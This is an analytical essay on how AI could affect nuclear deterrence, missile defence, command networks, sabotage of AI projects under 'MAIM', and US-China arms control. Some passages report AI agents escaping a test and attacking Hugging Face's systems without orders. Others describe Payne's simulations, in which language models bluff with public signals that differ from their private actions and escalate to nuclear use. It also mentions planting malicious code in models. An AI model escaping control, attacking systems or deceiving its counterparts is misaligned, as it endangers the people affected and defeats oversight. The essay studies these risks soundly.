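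Space-based interceptors are expensive because they can't stay above an enemy's launch sites. To reach a missile in its first few minutes, an interceptor has to orbit only 300 to 500 kilometres up, where it circles the Earth about every 90 minutes. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that keeping 20 interceptors within reach, two for each of ten missiles, would take 7,800 satellites, because nearly all of them would be out of range at any moment. Thin air at that height also drags satellites down within about five years, so the United States would have to build roughly 30,000 over two decades, at an average of $22 million each. Cheaper rockets would barely reduce the total, because launches make up less than 5 per cent of the cost.

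Faster decisions would shrink the constellation more, but by a limited amount. Suppose a missile burns for four minutes and the defender takes one minute to detect it and decide to fire, leaving three minutes for the interceptor to arrive. The area each satellite can cover grows roughly with the square of the interceptor's flight time. If AI eliminated the one-minute delay, the interceptor would have four minutes, and the constellation could be about 44 per cent smaller. A rival could cancel this reduction with missiles that burn out a minute sooner.

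Pimpale expects AI to make hardware about ten times cheaper, which would cut the cost of buying CBO's interceptor layer from $723 billion to about $72 billion. Even at a tenth of today's prices, a layer able to engage all of Russia's roughly 324 land-based intercontinental missiles would still cost about $2.3 trillion over 20 years, if the cost rose in proportion to the number launched together. That estimate doesn't cover missiles launched from submarines, which Russia could also use.

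CBO's system would be more useful after a first strike that left only ten missiles. But if the strike missed one submarine, its crew could fire up to twenty missiles from one place in quick succession. The attacked country could also shoot at the interceptors overhead before launching, since only a few would be within reach at a time.

### What the program's supporters say

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says that outside analysts get very large cost estimates by multiplying the cost of an old system, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Tom Karako, a missile-defence specialist at CSIS, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had to assume the number and type of interceptors. He credited CBO with admitting that it doesn't know what Golden Dome will cost, and said that no air defence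 can protect a whole country all the time.

Supporters also have a good technical argument for putting interceptors in orbit. Like Pimpale, they want to hit a missile before it releases its warheads. The Heritage Foundation's *CBO's Cost Estimate for Boost-Phase Missile Defenses*, a reply to an earlier CBO study, points out that this removes the need to tell warheads from decoys.

The Pentagon projects that Golden Dome will cost $185 billion, but The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* reports that this covers only the first ten years. CBO's $1.2 trillion estimate covers 20 years and possibly a larger system, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to. Harrison's estimates range from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the orbital interceptors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could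 Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

Guetlein seems to share some of the critics' doubts about price. Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) reported that he told Congress in April 2026 that the final design might leave out orbital interceptors because they cost too much. In August he said the interceptors would physically work, but the government would buy them only if they proved affordable and companies could build enough of them.

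### Tests so far

Golden Dome's first large tests concentrated on software and on passing data from sensors to weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, August 2026). Guetlein wants AI to combine the sensor data, choose a weapon for each threat and check whether the shot worked.

The orbital interceptors are at an earlier stage. The Space Force gave 12 companies prototype contracts worth up to $3.2 billion and set four tests, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome's Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. The companies must show that their components work, build something that can go into space, prove that it works there, and then prove that it works with the rest of Golden Dome. In August, Guetlein had heard that every company would pass the first test. But on 30 November, Bloomberg reported that officials had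 dropped several companies from parts of the competition for performing poorly, according to CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*. SpaceX lost its place in the software contest but can still compete to build the hardware.

Flight tests of Golden Dome's orbital interceptors should begin in 2027, and the Space Force plans to try to destroy a missile in flight in 2029, with purchases possible from 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*. The 2029 attempt and any purchases would come after Trump's target of summer 2028 for the first capabilities. The ground-based Next Generation Interceptor, meant to improve on the 44 existing interceptors, has passed two important tests after motor problems delayed it by 18 months, according to Novelly's (2026) *ICBM killer passes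 two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*.

China may have been the first to try an interception from orbit. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, a Chinese satellite called Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth in late October 2026. Three unnamed people described the test, and nobody has said publicly whether the projectile hit. A single attempt shows that China is working on the technology, but it doesn't bring China much closer to a working shield, which would need thousands of satellites for the same reasons as an American one.

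### Stopping the order to retaliate

Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American nuclear command network has more than 150 separate systems, while an essay from the US Military Academy's Modern War Institute puts the number above 250. An attacker would have to disable enough of them almost simultaneously so that no valid order could get through.

AI would add little to an attack on the toughest parts of a nuclear command network. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so knowing their location doesn't help much. The curve of the Earth hides airborne command posts from distant ground radar, which can't detect an aircraft at an altitude of 10 kilometres from more than about 400 kilometres away. But AI might make it easier to track these aircraft with other sensors, follow mobile command posts on land, or aim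 weapons at early-warning satellites.

Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten a command network, and also the hardest to judge. Outsiders can't assess flaws in secret software the way they can estimate the effect of distance, noise or cost on submarines or interceptors. A rival might also get no warning, as with other advances in software. AI already finds software flaws in civilian systems, as the escape of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026 showed. But those agents attacked a company's internet-connected systems, and nuclear command networks are probably among the best protected in the world.

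States also build in redundancy. Their networks use different software and radio frequencies, and some parts don't use digital technology at all. Suppose a government has five separate ways to send an order and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of blocking each. If the attempts are independent, there is about a 41 per cent chance that at least one route stays open. A flaw common to all five would make the chance of a route staying open much smaller, which is why it helps to keep some equipment old or simple. Defenders can also use AI to look for flaws, and nobody yet knows whether AI will help cyberattackers or defenders more.

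A cyberattack might be more useful for causing delay. An hour of confusion could stop a government from launching its silo missiles before incoming warheads destroyed them. It would have much less effect on a submarine, which can wait weeks for an order. The attacker would probably need continuing access to the network to prepare even a short disruption, and a rival that discovered the intrusion might think a first strike was coming.

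### Retaliation without an order from the capital

Some states have planned for the complete loss of their leaders. Each British prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" to the commanders of the missile submarines, and every submarine carries a copy in a safe. If a commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens the letter, which may tell him to retaliate. It could also reportedly tell him to hold fire, use his own judgement or put the submarine under an ally's command. Prime ministers keep their choice secret, so an attacker could never be sure that the submarine would not retaliate.

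The letters make a cyberattack against Britain less useful, because a submarine that loses contact with London can still fire. But if hackers cut every link while the country was unharmed, the commander would face the difficult task of judging whether Britain still existed. He could take days to decide, which makes a mistake less likely.

Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet-era system also called Dead Hand. Winter-Levy says it was designed to launch retaliation automatically if it detected that the national leadership was gone. The Modern War Institute calls it semi-automated and says it passes authority down to lower levels when an attack cuts leaders off. On either account, destroying the command posts in Moscow might not stop Russia from launching its missiles.

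North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command system. That could equally describe a machine or an instruction to officers. Some American analysts want the United States to build an AI-enabled "dead hand", an automatic launch system meant to make retaliation certain. Such a system would strengthen deterrence only if it never mistook an accident or a computer fault for an attack.

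### AI inside a state's own warning system

The United States and China have both promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute cites a warning from Herbert Lin of Stanford University that such promises often leave unclear whether human control extends to judging early-warning data or recommending targets. A president could keep sole authority to order a launch and still rely on a machine for nearly all information about an incoming attack.

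False alarms are a serious problem even for a good warning system, because real nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose a system gives one false alarm every two years and the chance of an actual attack is 1 per cent a year. Only about one alarm in 50 would then be real. If AI reduced false alarms to one every 20 years, about one alarm in six would be real. Most would still be false, and officials who had seen so few mistakes might be much readier to believe the next false alarm.

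In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five. The alarm was caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds. An AI system might have recognised the reflection if engineers had trained it on similar ones, but there is no data from an actual nuclear attack to train any system on. AI could also weaken the practice of waiting for two independent kinds of sensor to agree. If one model interprets both sets of data, a single error can make both appear to confirm an attack.

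AI could give leaders more time by analysing sensor data in seconds. This would help only if they used the extra time to think, and they may instead plan to make decisions faster. Guetlein told reporters that Golden Dome's operators would be able to choose how much to automate, "from none to fully automated", and that they would want more automation as a fight sped up. If an interceptor needs to fire within a minute, there is little time for discussion. Automating that shot is much less dangerous than automating a nuclear launch, but firing at a rival's satellite launch after misidentifying it as an attack could still start a crisis.

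A rival might also feed the system false data, and leaders could then receive a confident recommendation based on it. They might not catch the deception, because people tend to stop checking reliable machines, as the experiment Horowitz cites showed. The risk would be lower if a government used AI only to look for innocent explanations for an alarm, not to recommend a response.

### Simulated crises between AI models

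In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested how language models behave in a nuclear crisis. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played each of the other two six times and a copy of itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a fear of an enemy first strike. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

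On every turn, each model first assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which didn't have to match the signal. The 30 actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers to show which were more extreme. Both models acted at the same time. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one and notified only that model.

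The models often bluffed and reasoned about what their opponents believed. Payne found no sign that a nuclear taboo held them back, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to give in. Under pressure the models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw.

Deadlines greatly changed the results. Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline, but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and six of its eight with one. It had seemed passive in the open-ended games, but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it was about to lose at the deadline. These win rates come from very few games.

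The simulation can show that a model's choices in a crisis may depend heavily on how the crisis is described. This is a useful warning for governments that want AI advice, because a model that seems cautious in one exercise may recommend escalation in another. In earlier work that Payne cites, Lamparth and colleagues found in 2024 that language models were more aggressive than human national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, and that the wording of the scenario strongly affected the models.

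Payne's study can't show how likely AI is to cause a nuclear war. The models faced no real consequences and may have treated the exercise as a game to win. The rules also encouraged some of the behaviour Payne reports, since a player that must choose a public signal and a private action separately will naturally consider deception. No people played the same games, so the results don't show whether humans would have escalated less. The models' written explanations also may not reveal why they acted as they did.

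In a real crisis, a model would be more likely to advise officials than to command missiles, and Payne didn't test what officials do with such advice. An experiment could give two groups of experienced officials the same crisis, let only one group consult a model, and compare how often each chose to escalate.

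## How rivals might react before a project succeeded

A government that expects to lose its ability to retaliate has the most reason to act before that happens. Suppose China's leaders thought an American AI project had only a one in ten chance of producing a way to disarm them. They couldn't safely wait to find out, because once the project succeeded, they could no longer threaten retaliation to stop it. Their fear could cause a crisis even if the project would have failed.

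As a rough rule, attacking the project is worth the risk to a rival if p × s × L is greater than w × W, where p is the chance that the project succeeds, L is the loss if it does, s is the share by which an attack would cut that chance, w is the chance that the attack starts a war, and W is the loss from the war. If L and W are equal, p is 10 per cent and the attack would halve it, the rival should accept up to a 5 per cent risk of war. The risk from a hidden cyberattack might be below that limit, but the risk from a missile strike on an American data centre would probably be far above it.

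States have attacked unfinished nuclear programmes before. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three targeted states had nuclear weapons. American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Fear of a future weapon can lead to an attack, but these cases give little reason to think that a state would attack a nuclear-armed great power.

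Leaders would find p especially hard to estimate for AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that analysts cannot count AI capability the way they count aircraft or missiles. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war. A government might also misjudge its chances because its rival had secretly hacked its systems. Rendall and his colleagues add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

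### Why a government project might look worse

A commercial developer reveals a lot about its technology by selling it. Foreign analysts can test its models, and American complaints about distillation suggest that even banned users get access. A secret military project would take its best models off the market. Rivals would then know that the project's purpose was military, but would have to judge its progress from satellite pictures of its data centres, its electricity use and whatever their spies could learn.

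*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues against an American Manhattan Project for AI. One of its main objections is that rivals might react before the project succeeded. It argues that the project would be too large to hide, and that its supporters assume rivals would accept permanent inferiority instead of trying to prevent it. Rendall and his colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an openly military American project meant to beat China could prompt it to start racing.

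The difference between a state project and a private one may be smaller than this suggests. Eight companies already have agreements to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, so a cautious Chinese planner might treat their laboratories as military. A government project would also give China someone to negotiate with. A president who promised to stop a training run at a state laboratory could order his own officials to do it, but he has no clear legal power to give a private company the same order.

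An attack on American AI could lead to a state project. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects the US government to take a more active role in AI development if China starts to sabotage it. Companies that had lost data centres in a foreign state's attack would probably want military protection, and the public would be more willing to pay for it.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

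Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that states would sabotage any rival that seemed close to sole control of superintelligence, and that every state should expect this. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War term for a situation in which two states can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

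Hendrycks and colleagues describe the sabotage as a series of escalating steps. A state would begin with espionage. It might then use hackers or blackmailed employees to quietly corrupt a training run, so that the finished model performed badly and the developer didn't know why. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres would come later, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think the lower steps would usually be enough.

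The threat of sabotage is supposed to deter states because a bid for dominance has little value if rivals will wreck it. Each state would then prefer to develop AI more slowly and let the others see enough of its work to be reassured. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) stresses that MAIM works by stopping a project early, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack. A saboteur therefore doesn't need forces that can survive a first strike. It doesn't even have to reveal itself, because a developer that expects sabotage has reason to slow down no matter who would carry it out.

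Critics at RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, object that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop, because the worst it risks by carrying on is losing the project it would otherwise have given up, and it might succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined racer would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would warn everyone else. This is a good reason to expect delay, but they partly concede the objection, because a slower, better-protected state is still racing. The threat would deter more if the state stood to lose more than the project. For example, an attack on a data centre that also served millions of paying customers would destroy a company's current income along with its next model.

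Hendrycks and Khoja want states to treat "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves, as the activity most worth stopping. This line is blurry. If Aschenbrenner's forecast came true and Claude automated 95 per cent of Anthropic's research, people would still do the other 5 per cent, and China would have to decide whether that was close enough. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without exact limits. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no state has taken down the American power grid. But AI companies make money from every step towards automated research, whereas nobody profits from moving gradually towards the destruction of a power grid.

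### Whether China would act, and whether it would work

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims: China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, it would then sabotage American AI, and the United States would back down to avoid a world war. He puts the probability of the first claim at about 70 per cent, and of each of the others at about 60 per cent if the earlier ones hold. The probability that all three hold is therefore about 25 per cent.

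China would first have to notice the danger. Delaney expects its spies to follow American progress closely, because the laboratories' security is too weak to keep them out. But he notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so they might see the work and miss its importance. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, thinks a rival could also have too little time to respond, because automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years. Both estimates are forecasts, since nobody has seen such a process happen.

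Chinese leaders would then have to believe they faced ruin. Delaney lists the strength of nuclear deterrence as the main reason they might not believe this. If they were confident their submarines and mobile launchers would survive, an American lead in AI would be serious but not fatal, and they would have much less reason to risk a war. Measures that protect China's nuclear forces could therefore make American data centres safer from attack.

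Rivals could stop the project most easily now, while training depends on a small number of very large data centres. China might also plant malicious code in a model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States afraid to use its own AI in weapons. The United States could respond by spreading training across many sites or moving it underground, but that would take time and money. Sabotage might also backfire. Iraq responded to the 1981 bombing of its reactor by starting a larger and more secret weapons programme.

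If foreign hackers can sabotage an AI laboratory, they can probably also steal from it. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the very strictest computer security for these laboratories, because it would stop rivals from seeing what the laboratories were doing and make them more likely to use missiles. Aschenbrenner, however, wants much tighter security to stop China from stealing model weights, and the United States could not fully satisfy both him and Hendrycks.

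The risk of war depends heavily on how a rival attacks. Delaney's list of possible attacks starts with hacking, followed by hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, killing leading researchers and launching conventional missiles. It ends with nuclear explosions, including some high above the United States that would damage electronics across much of the country. States already hack one another routinely, but American officers who saw a long-range Chinese missile approaching could not reliably tell whether its warhead was conventional or nuclear.

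Delaney thinks most Americans would rather negotiate than risk nuclear war for dominance, particularly if China offered to slow its own work too. But American leaders might think China was bluffing or fear looking weak. If China sabotaged American laboratories while racing ahead itself, he expects the United States to escalate. Even a six-month delay could matter a great deal in that case, because it would erase most of the seven-month American lead that Pimpale estimates.

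Delaney's 25 per cent is a rough figure. Adding ten points to each of his three estimates raises it to 39 per cent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15. He presents it as the chance that these pressures will slow AI by at least six months, but his own numbers put that chance at 42 per cent, because he counts his second claim as true only if Chinese attacks cause a delay of that length. The 25 per cent is the chance that this happens and the United States also backs down. His definition also leaves out the best outcome for MAIM's supporters, in which the threat alone is enough and China never attacks.

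### A race that a bigger disaster would not stop

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which states deploy AGI even when they expect to be worse off than if nobody had. Tan calls the conditions that produce this result the "suicide region". The result contradicts many people's hope that states will hold back from AGI if the possible disaster is terrible enough, as they have held back from nuclear war.

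A simplified version of his game shows why. Two states can each deploy AGI at a cost of 10. If it works, which has an 80 per cent chance, the state that deployed first wins 100 and the other gets nothing. If it escapes control, which has a 20 per cent chance, both lose D. The expected payoff for the state that deploys first is 0.8 × 100 − 10 − 0.2 × D, or 70 − 0.2 × D. The other state's is −0.2 × D. Going first is better by 70 whatever the value of D, because a state loses D in a disaster whichever state caused it.

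| Loss to each state from disaster (D) | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff if the rival deploys first | Holding back is better if the rival would then deploy with a probability below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | −20 | Never better |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 65% |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 96.5% |

The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan says he is modelling a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default, whatever the other state does. The last column shows the results without that assumption, with a payoff of zero for both states if neither deploys. The size of the disaster then matters a great deal. When D is 10,000, a state should hold back even if that lowers the chance of its rival deploying only from 100 to 96 per cent.

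Nuclear deterrence works because a state that doesn't attack has good reason to expect no nuclear war, so the damage from retaliation counts against attacking. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to start racing at all. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the expected harm from losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of getting it first. The two models are compatible because Tan's covers the later decision to finish a race.

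Tan also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, because he expects AGI to end the loser's independence. But a state that still had its nuclear missiles would keep much of its independence. If the loser kept a payoff of 50, the advantage of deploying first would fall from 70 to 30 in the simplified game. So the model can't be used to show that AGI would end deterrence, because its assumptions already include much of that conclusion.

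Tan proposes to end the race by making reckless developers liable for damage or by sharing the prize. In the simplified game, a winner that had to hand over about 44 per cent of the prize would gain nothing by going first. A government could impose such rules on companies within its borders, but nobody could enforce them on a state that had won the race and gained the power Tan expects AGI to bring. Sabotage is a crude substitute, because it gives the trailing state a way to stop the leader before the prize exists.

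### Making retaliation harder to stop

A threatened state that thought sabotage too dangerous could change its own nuclear forces instead. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think this could make AGI dangerous no matter who built it first. They argue that the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence holds, and that states will take great risks to save deterrence if AGI seems about to break it.

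The United States might let more officers order a nuclear launch, in case a drone killed the president. Other states might build "dead hand" systems that fired automatically unless someone sent a coded message at regular intervals. Suppose such a system needed a message every day, with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake each time. The chance of an accidental nuclear launch over 30 years would be about 1 per cent, or about 5 per cent if five states had such systems.

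Goldstein and Salib also imagine a weak state that threatens to blow up a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause nuclear winter, a long global cooling. Missile defences could not stop the explosion. But in most studies, nuclear winter comes from the soot of burning cities, and bombs in a remote place would produce far less soot. The threat would also be hard to believe, because the state would be killing its own people first. Delegated authority and automatic launch are more plausible responses, since Britain and Russia already have versions of them.

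Deterrence has limits even when it works. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities for Ukraine. A state with AGI might therefore win wars in third countries while staying away from its rival's territory. If China led in AI, the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory but might be unable to resist Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A state that foresaw this would have a reason to sabotage its rival's AI even if it thought its own missiles were safe.

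### More warheads, faster launches and attacks on satellites

Building more weapons is the simplest response, and China's new silo fields show that a state can do it quickly. How much it helps depends on why an attack might succeed. If each launcher's chance of surviving is independent of the others', doubling the number of launchers about doubles the number that survive. But if the attacker has software that can find every launcher of a certain type, building more of that type doesn't help. A state that feared such a breakthrough would do better to own several kinds of weapon that hide in different ways. It might well do both, and its rival would see only a larger arsenal.

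Launch on warning is quicker to adopt, because it needs satellites and radars but no new missiles. It protects missiles in silos well, but it would do little for a submarine trailed by an enemy submarine, because early-warning satellites can't detect a torpedo. A government that feared for its submarines might let their captains launch their missiles if attacked, and a captain who mistook an accident for a torpedo could then start a nuclear war.

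Dispersing submarines, launchers and bombers is usually safer because it doesn't require anyone to fire early. But a state would also disperse its forces before attacking, and the other side might respond by dispersing its own. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, so dispersal would mean putting nuclear weapons on trucks, where accidents and theft are more likely.

A state that relied on mobile launchers could also attack the satellites that were looking for them. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile and created more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. Missiles worked best when each side had a few large satellites. A state would need hundreds of missiles to destroy hundreds of small ones, and the debris would endanger its own spacecraft. Jamming radio links and dazzling cameras with lasers would be cheaper and easier to reverse, and Russia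 may already use its Peresvet lasers to dazzle satellites.

Attacks on satellites are especially dangerous in a crisis because their motive can be unclear. A state might blind its enemy's satellites because it fears an attack and wants to hide its launchers, or because it wants to hide a first strike of its own. If the satellites also helped to warn of missile launches, the victim would have only minutes to decide which motive was behind the attack.

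### What states could promise each other

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, looked for safer responses in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021). She expected sensors and data analysis to expose mobile missiles, and perhaps submarines, within 20 to 25 years. She thought the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would all lose the ability to hide these weapons at about the same time, because each would keep up with the technology.

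Gottemoeller suggested that this shared weakness might be stabilising. That seems optimistic, because if both sides' weapons are exposed, whoever strikes first may escape retaliation. She recognised this danger, warning that every nuclear power could come under pressure to launch its weapons before losing them. A large American lead in AI would also change her timetable, exposing Russia's and China's forces years before America's.

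She set out several ways to negotiate. States could declare each other's retaliatory forces off limits, but such a declaration would be easy to make and to break. In 1994 the American and Russian presidents agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, but crews could restore the old targets within minutes. A promise to keep attack submarines out of a rival's home waters would be a stronger commitment because moving them back takes days, although a submarine could break the promise undetected.

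States could also make their behaviour more predictable by exchanging information, discussing how to protect their forces and improving the links between their leaders. Earlier arms treaties barred each side from interfering with the satellites that checked compliance, and Gottemoeller would extend that protection to the new sensors. But the satellites that count launchers for a treaty can also help to target them. States might therefore allow photographs a few times a day, which is enough for counting, and restrict the continuous tracking that an attacker would need.

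Gottemoeller's remaining suggestion was to limit the technologies themselves. Such limits are most practical for large objects. Other countries could count thousands of interceptors in orbit, and a treaty limited American and Russian missile defences until the United States withdrew in 2002. Software that finds launchers in existing images is almost impossible to count, yet it is the most likely source of a sudden threat to mobile missiles. Gottemoeller accepted that limits on hardware would no longer be enough, though she thought better sensors and data analysis would help inspectors as well as attackers.

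### Arms control after New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules, and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty had therefore lost much of its value as reassurance before it expired in February 2026. Its end still matters for AI because either country can now lawfully add warheads to its existing missiles if it fears that AI will soon help its rival locate more of those missiles.

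Even under a new treaty on the same lines, Russia wouldn't learn what American AI could do. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain how inspectors dealt with a similar problem under an earlier treaty. It banned a Soviet missile, the SS-20, that looked from the outside like a permitted one, the SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted, and experts from both countries could check the measurement. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no equivalent test, because researchers can't yet examine a model and prove to everyone's satisfaction what it will do. They also worry that AI would change during the years it takes to negotiate a treaty. For now, they favour confidence-building measures, which make military activity more open without setting limits.

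States may find it easier to inspect chips than models. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose adding a small security processor to each powerful AI chip. The processor would produce evidence of what the chip had been used for and could block uses an agreement had banned. The United States might use these processors to prove to China that no American data centre was training a model above an agreed size.

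China would have good reason to distrust a security processor designed in America. Aarne and Petrie recall long-standing suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They propose that rivals design the processor together, or that each side make its own and put both on every chip, which would shut down if the two processors disagreed. International inspectors would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. Testing one in 1,000 would give them about a 10 per cent chance of catching a batch of 100 altered chips, a 63 per cent chance with 1,000 altered chips, and over 99 per cent with 5,000.

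This would protect well against a secret training run, which needs a very large number of chips, but poorly against the threats that matter most to a missile crew. Once someone has trained a model, a government could probably use it to search satellite images or sonar recordings with far fewer chips than the training took, and those could be old chips with no security processor. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would escape the system. Their proposal could reassure a rival that nobody was about to gain a large lead in AI, but it couldn't show that nobody was using existing AI to find the rival's weapons.

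### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have made one agreement on AI and nuclear weapons. In Peru in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". When Americans raised the danger of runaway AI, the Chinese side changed the subject to American controls on chip exports.

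Talks on AI safety then stopped for about two years, as *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reports. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart them, and China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

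US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said after that session that the two sides would set up an "incident line". They also wanted to agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable AI agents and non-state hackers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Both governments endorsed the dialogue and the line at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that week, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gave November as the date of the next round.

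On 10 November, Bessent said the round would be held in Shenzhen alongside an Asia-Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November. He expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about how far the two countries' interests differ. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

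The incident line could help keep an accident from being mistaken for sabotage. If American AI agents attacked a Chinese power company without orders, as OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face in July, officials in Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, especially if they already expected sabotage. A quick call could help if China believed it, but a government that was carrying out sabotage would also have good reason to call and say it was an accident.

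The announcements don't limit missile tracking, submarine hunting, interceptors or the size of AI training runs. Treasury and trade officials, who don't control nuclear forces, have led the talks. Trump and Xi have also agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase quoted in Anews' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026). They seem to mean steady relations in general, including trade, rather than the narrower condition in which neither side has reason to strike first. To reassure each other about a first strike, they would have to bring in the officers who run their missiles and submarines and discuss forces that both countries work hard to keep secret.
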